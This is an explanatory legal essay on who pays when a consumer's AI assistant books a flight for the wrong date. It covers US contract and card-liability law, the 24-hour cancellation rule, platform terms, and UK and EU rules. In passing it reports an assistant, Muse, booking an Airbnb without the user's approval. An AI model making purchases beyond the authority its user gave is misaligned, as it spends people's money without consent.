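Maya probably has a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The official commentary compares the program to a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters finished the act in 1999, but they anticipated software that could learn and left courts room to adapt the definition to it.

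The act also lets an individual cancel a mistaken transaction with another party's automated system if the system gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. This probably won't help Maya, because the rule covers errors "made by the individual" and her assistant made this one. Most airline sites also show a summary before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct errors. No court appears to have decided whether the rule extends to mistakes by a buyer's own AI assistant.

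The general law of mistake is also a weak basis for a claim. A court may release someone from a contract if the other side knew or should have known about their mistake, but a ticket booked for the wrong day looks normal to the airline.

Maya's best chance of a refund is a Transportation Department rule for flights to, from or within the United States. If a customer books at least a week before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow cancellation without penalty during that time. Maya's flight is nine days away, so she booked early enough. If this airline offers free cancellation, she has until 09:14 on Tuesday to cancel and recover the full $700, and she doesn't have to prove whose mistake it was.

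The airline may instead comply by offering a free hold, and then it doesn't have to refund a ticket the assistant has already bought. The rule also doesn't require online travel agencies to offer the same terms. Maya should be careful how she explains the error to an airline like United, which reserves the right to cancel bookings made by unauthorised assistants.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot wrongly telling Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. That chatbot gave out information for the seller, while Maya's assistant acts for the buyer. If the principle is that companies and people are responsible for the software they use, it favours the airline in her case.

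### The claim against the card issuer

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives a seller good reason to believe that someone has permission to use the card.

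A federal appeals court applied this definition in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* in 1991. A company had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and he also used it for others. The court held the company liable because sellers had reason to think he was allowed to buy the fuel. An issuer could make the same argument about Maya, who gave her assistant the means to pay. The comparison isn't exact because the pilot was a person. No court appears to have decided how the definition applies to an AI assistant.

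She could instead report a billing error, which includes a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed. But the airline is willing to fly her on the day printed on the ticket.

If the assistant pays from a bank account or with a debit card, a different federal law applies, and it gives the customer less protection here. Under the official interpretation, a customer who gives someone access to her account is fully liable for payments that go beyond what she authorized, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Here too, courts haven't settled whether software counts as a person who has been given access.

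Someone who never approved the booking has a stronger case. If records confirmed the Meta employee's report that Muse booked an Airbnb without approval, the employee could argue that Muse had no authority to make the purchase. The card issuer might answer that the employee gave Muse apparent authority by connecting a card to it, a kind of argument that succeeded in the fuel-card case.

### The claim against the platform, and what its terms promise

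Maya's most obvious claim seems to be against the platform, since its assistant chose the wrong date. She could argue that the platform broke its contract with her or was negligent. But many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and platforms usually limit their liability in their terms. OpenAI's general terms for American consumers, for example, have capped it at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is greater. Many platforms' terms also require arbitration, so a dispute like this may never produce a public ruling.

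Maya could also have a claim based on Meta's advertising, which says that Muse checks with users before making a purchase and that they can pay "safely across the internet". If Muse bought the ticket without asking, breaking that promise could support a claim under consumer-protection law. If Muse asked and Maya approved a request that showed the wrong date, Meta did what it had advertised.

Users could easily assume that the Link purchase protection Meta advertises covers this kind of mistake. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) sets out who qualifies and what the cover includes:

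| Question | Stripe's terms |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Residents of the United States |
| What kinds of purchase qualify? | Physical items and digital subscriptions from eligible sellers |
| Do the same coverage terms apply to Muse? | Muse purchases made in the United States have their own |
| Who pays a claim? | An insurance company; Stripe has no duty to pay if the insurer refuses |
| Can the programme end? | Stripe can change or end it at any time |

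The terms don't mention travel, and a plane ticket is neither a physical item nor a digital subscription, so Maya shouldn't count on the protection unless the separate coverage terms for Muse clearly include flights. Even then, coverage for price drops or lost items wouldn't compensate her for a flight booked for the wrong date.

Link directs customers to different companies for different problems. Its support team handles duplicate charges and charges above the approved amount, the seller handles late or damaged goods, and the assistant's platform handles complaints that the assistant chose the wrong product. Link's refusal to handle those complaints is consistent with Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, which make customers responsible for their purchases.

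This division makes sense, because Link didn't choose the flight. But Link will send Maya to a platform that may have disclaimed the loss, and the airline can say it issued a valid ticket. She will probably bear most of the loss herself unless the 24-hour rule applies or a customer-service representative makes an exception.

### The same mistake in Britain and the European Union

In London, Maya's card issuer would give her much the same answer. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't consent to. It can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used her card correctly. But if Maya approved a £230 payment to the airline, the bank has good evidence that she consented, even if she was mistaken about what she was buying.

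European Union law has similar rules. In both systems, the check that authenticates a customer's online payment generally has to be linked to a specific amount and payee. Like a basic mandate, the check doesn't cover the travel date.

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also protects British credit-card customers on purchases over £100. It makes the card issuer share the seller's liability for a breach of contract or misrepresentation. Maya's £230 fare is large enough, but the airline hasn't broken its contract or misled her. She also can't use the 14-day right to cancel online purchases, which doesn't cover flights or hotel stays on specific dates.

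She may have a better claim against the platform in Britain than in Boston. If she pays for the assistant, the Consumer Rights Act requires the platform to provide the service with reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't exclude that duty. She would still have to show that a lack of care caused the mistake. The platform would have a weak defence if it never compared the booking with her request, but a good one if it asked her to confirm the correct details. No British court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

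EU consumer law extends some rights to people who provide personal data instead of paying for a digital service, which could protect users of a free assistant. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so a traveller couldn't use them to recover a wasted fare.

### Binding rules and regulators' guidance

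None of the laws described so far was written for AI assistants, but regulators have begun to explain how existing law applies to them. In guidance published in March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, as they would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The guidance isn't law, but the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the consumer laws behind it.

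The guidance is most useful when a seller's AI misleads a customer. It also makes clear that a platform can't advertise careful supervision and then blame the software for bypassing it. It doesn't entitle Maya to an automatic refund when her own assistant makes an ordinary mistake.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use AI agents that shop for people. The report discusses future technology, but the law it describes is binding. Under that law, Maya can ask the platform for a copy of her personal data and should normally receive it within a month. The copy should include much of what the platform recorded about her request and the purchase, which she could use as evidence.

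The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2024 it announced several cases against companies that made misleading claims about AI, and said that AI is not exempt from existing law. One of the companies, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC could use the same power against a platform that promised to ask before every purchase and didn't. An FTC case can stop a misleading practice, but it doesn't necessarily get each customer's money back.

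Congress is considering a more specific law, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. According to Luitel, it would generally require assistants that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. It would not expressly require records that connect the user's request with the seller's and payment company's records, though an investigator would need that connection in the shirt case.

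The EU's AI Act is binding, but it does little to settle who pays. It requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, which might help Priya when she gets a message from Maya's assistant. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

### Who should bear the loss

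One approach, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to make whoever could have prevented a loss most cheaply pay for it. Suppose one booking in 500 has the wrong date and each mistake costs $700. The average loss is $1.40 per booking. If software that compares the ticket with the user's request costs ten cents per booking and catches 80% of these errors, it prevents an average of $1.12 in losses per booking. A platform that had to pay for the errors would have a clear reason to add the check.

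These invented figures illustrate why the platform is often the best party to bear the loss. It has the user's request and the booking details, and it can fix the same error for every user at once. It can also spread the cost through a small fee, while one wasted ticket can be a serious loss for a customer.

The platforms' best counterargument is that only Maya knows what she wants. If she asks for a flight "next Tuesday" and the platform reasonably picks a different Tuesday from the one she meant, she could have prevented the error by giving the date. A company that had to refund every disappointing trip would attract false claims from people who had changed their minds. It might also protect itself by asking for approval at every step, which would add to approval fatigue.

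The seller can sometimes undo a mistake more cheaply than anyone can prevent it. An airline that gets a seat back nine days before departure has a fair chance of reselling it, so a free cancellation period may cost it much less than $700. This is a good argument for the American 24-hour rule, which also helps people who make their own typing errors. Beyond that period, making airlines pay for errors they can't see would raise fares for other passengers and give more airlines a reason to ban assistants.

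The fairest rule would therefore depend on where the error began, which good records can often show:

| What the records show | Who should normally bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Maya's request was ambiguous, and she approved a clear summary with the wrong date | Maya |
| Maya saw the right date, but the assistant ordered another | The platform |
| Maya asked for the right date, but the platform showed her only the price | The platform |
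| Maya's mandate allowed only the right date, but the airline sold her another | The airline |

This rule would also reward better designs. If a platform showed users the date from the airline's own order and they approved it, the platform would have a defence. An airline that accepted dated mandates could show what the customer had allowed.

The rule doesn't work as well for OpenClaw, because Maya would be running the platform herself and the company that supplies the model may never have seen the airline's order. She would have more control than a Muse customer, but she would probably have nobody to ask for a refund.
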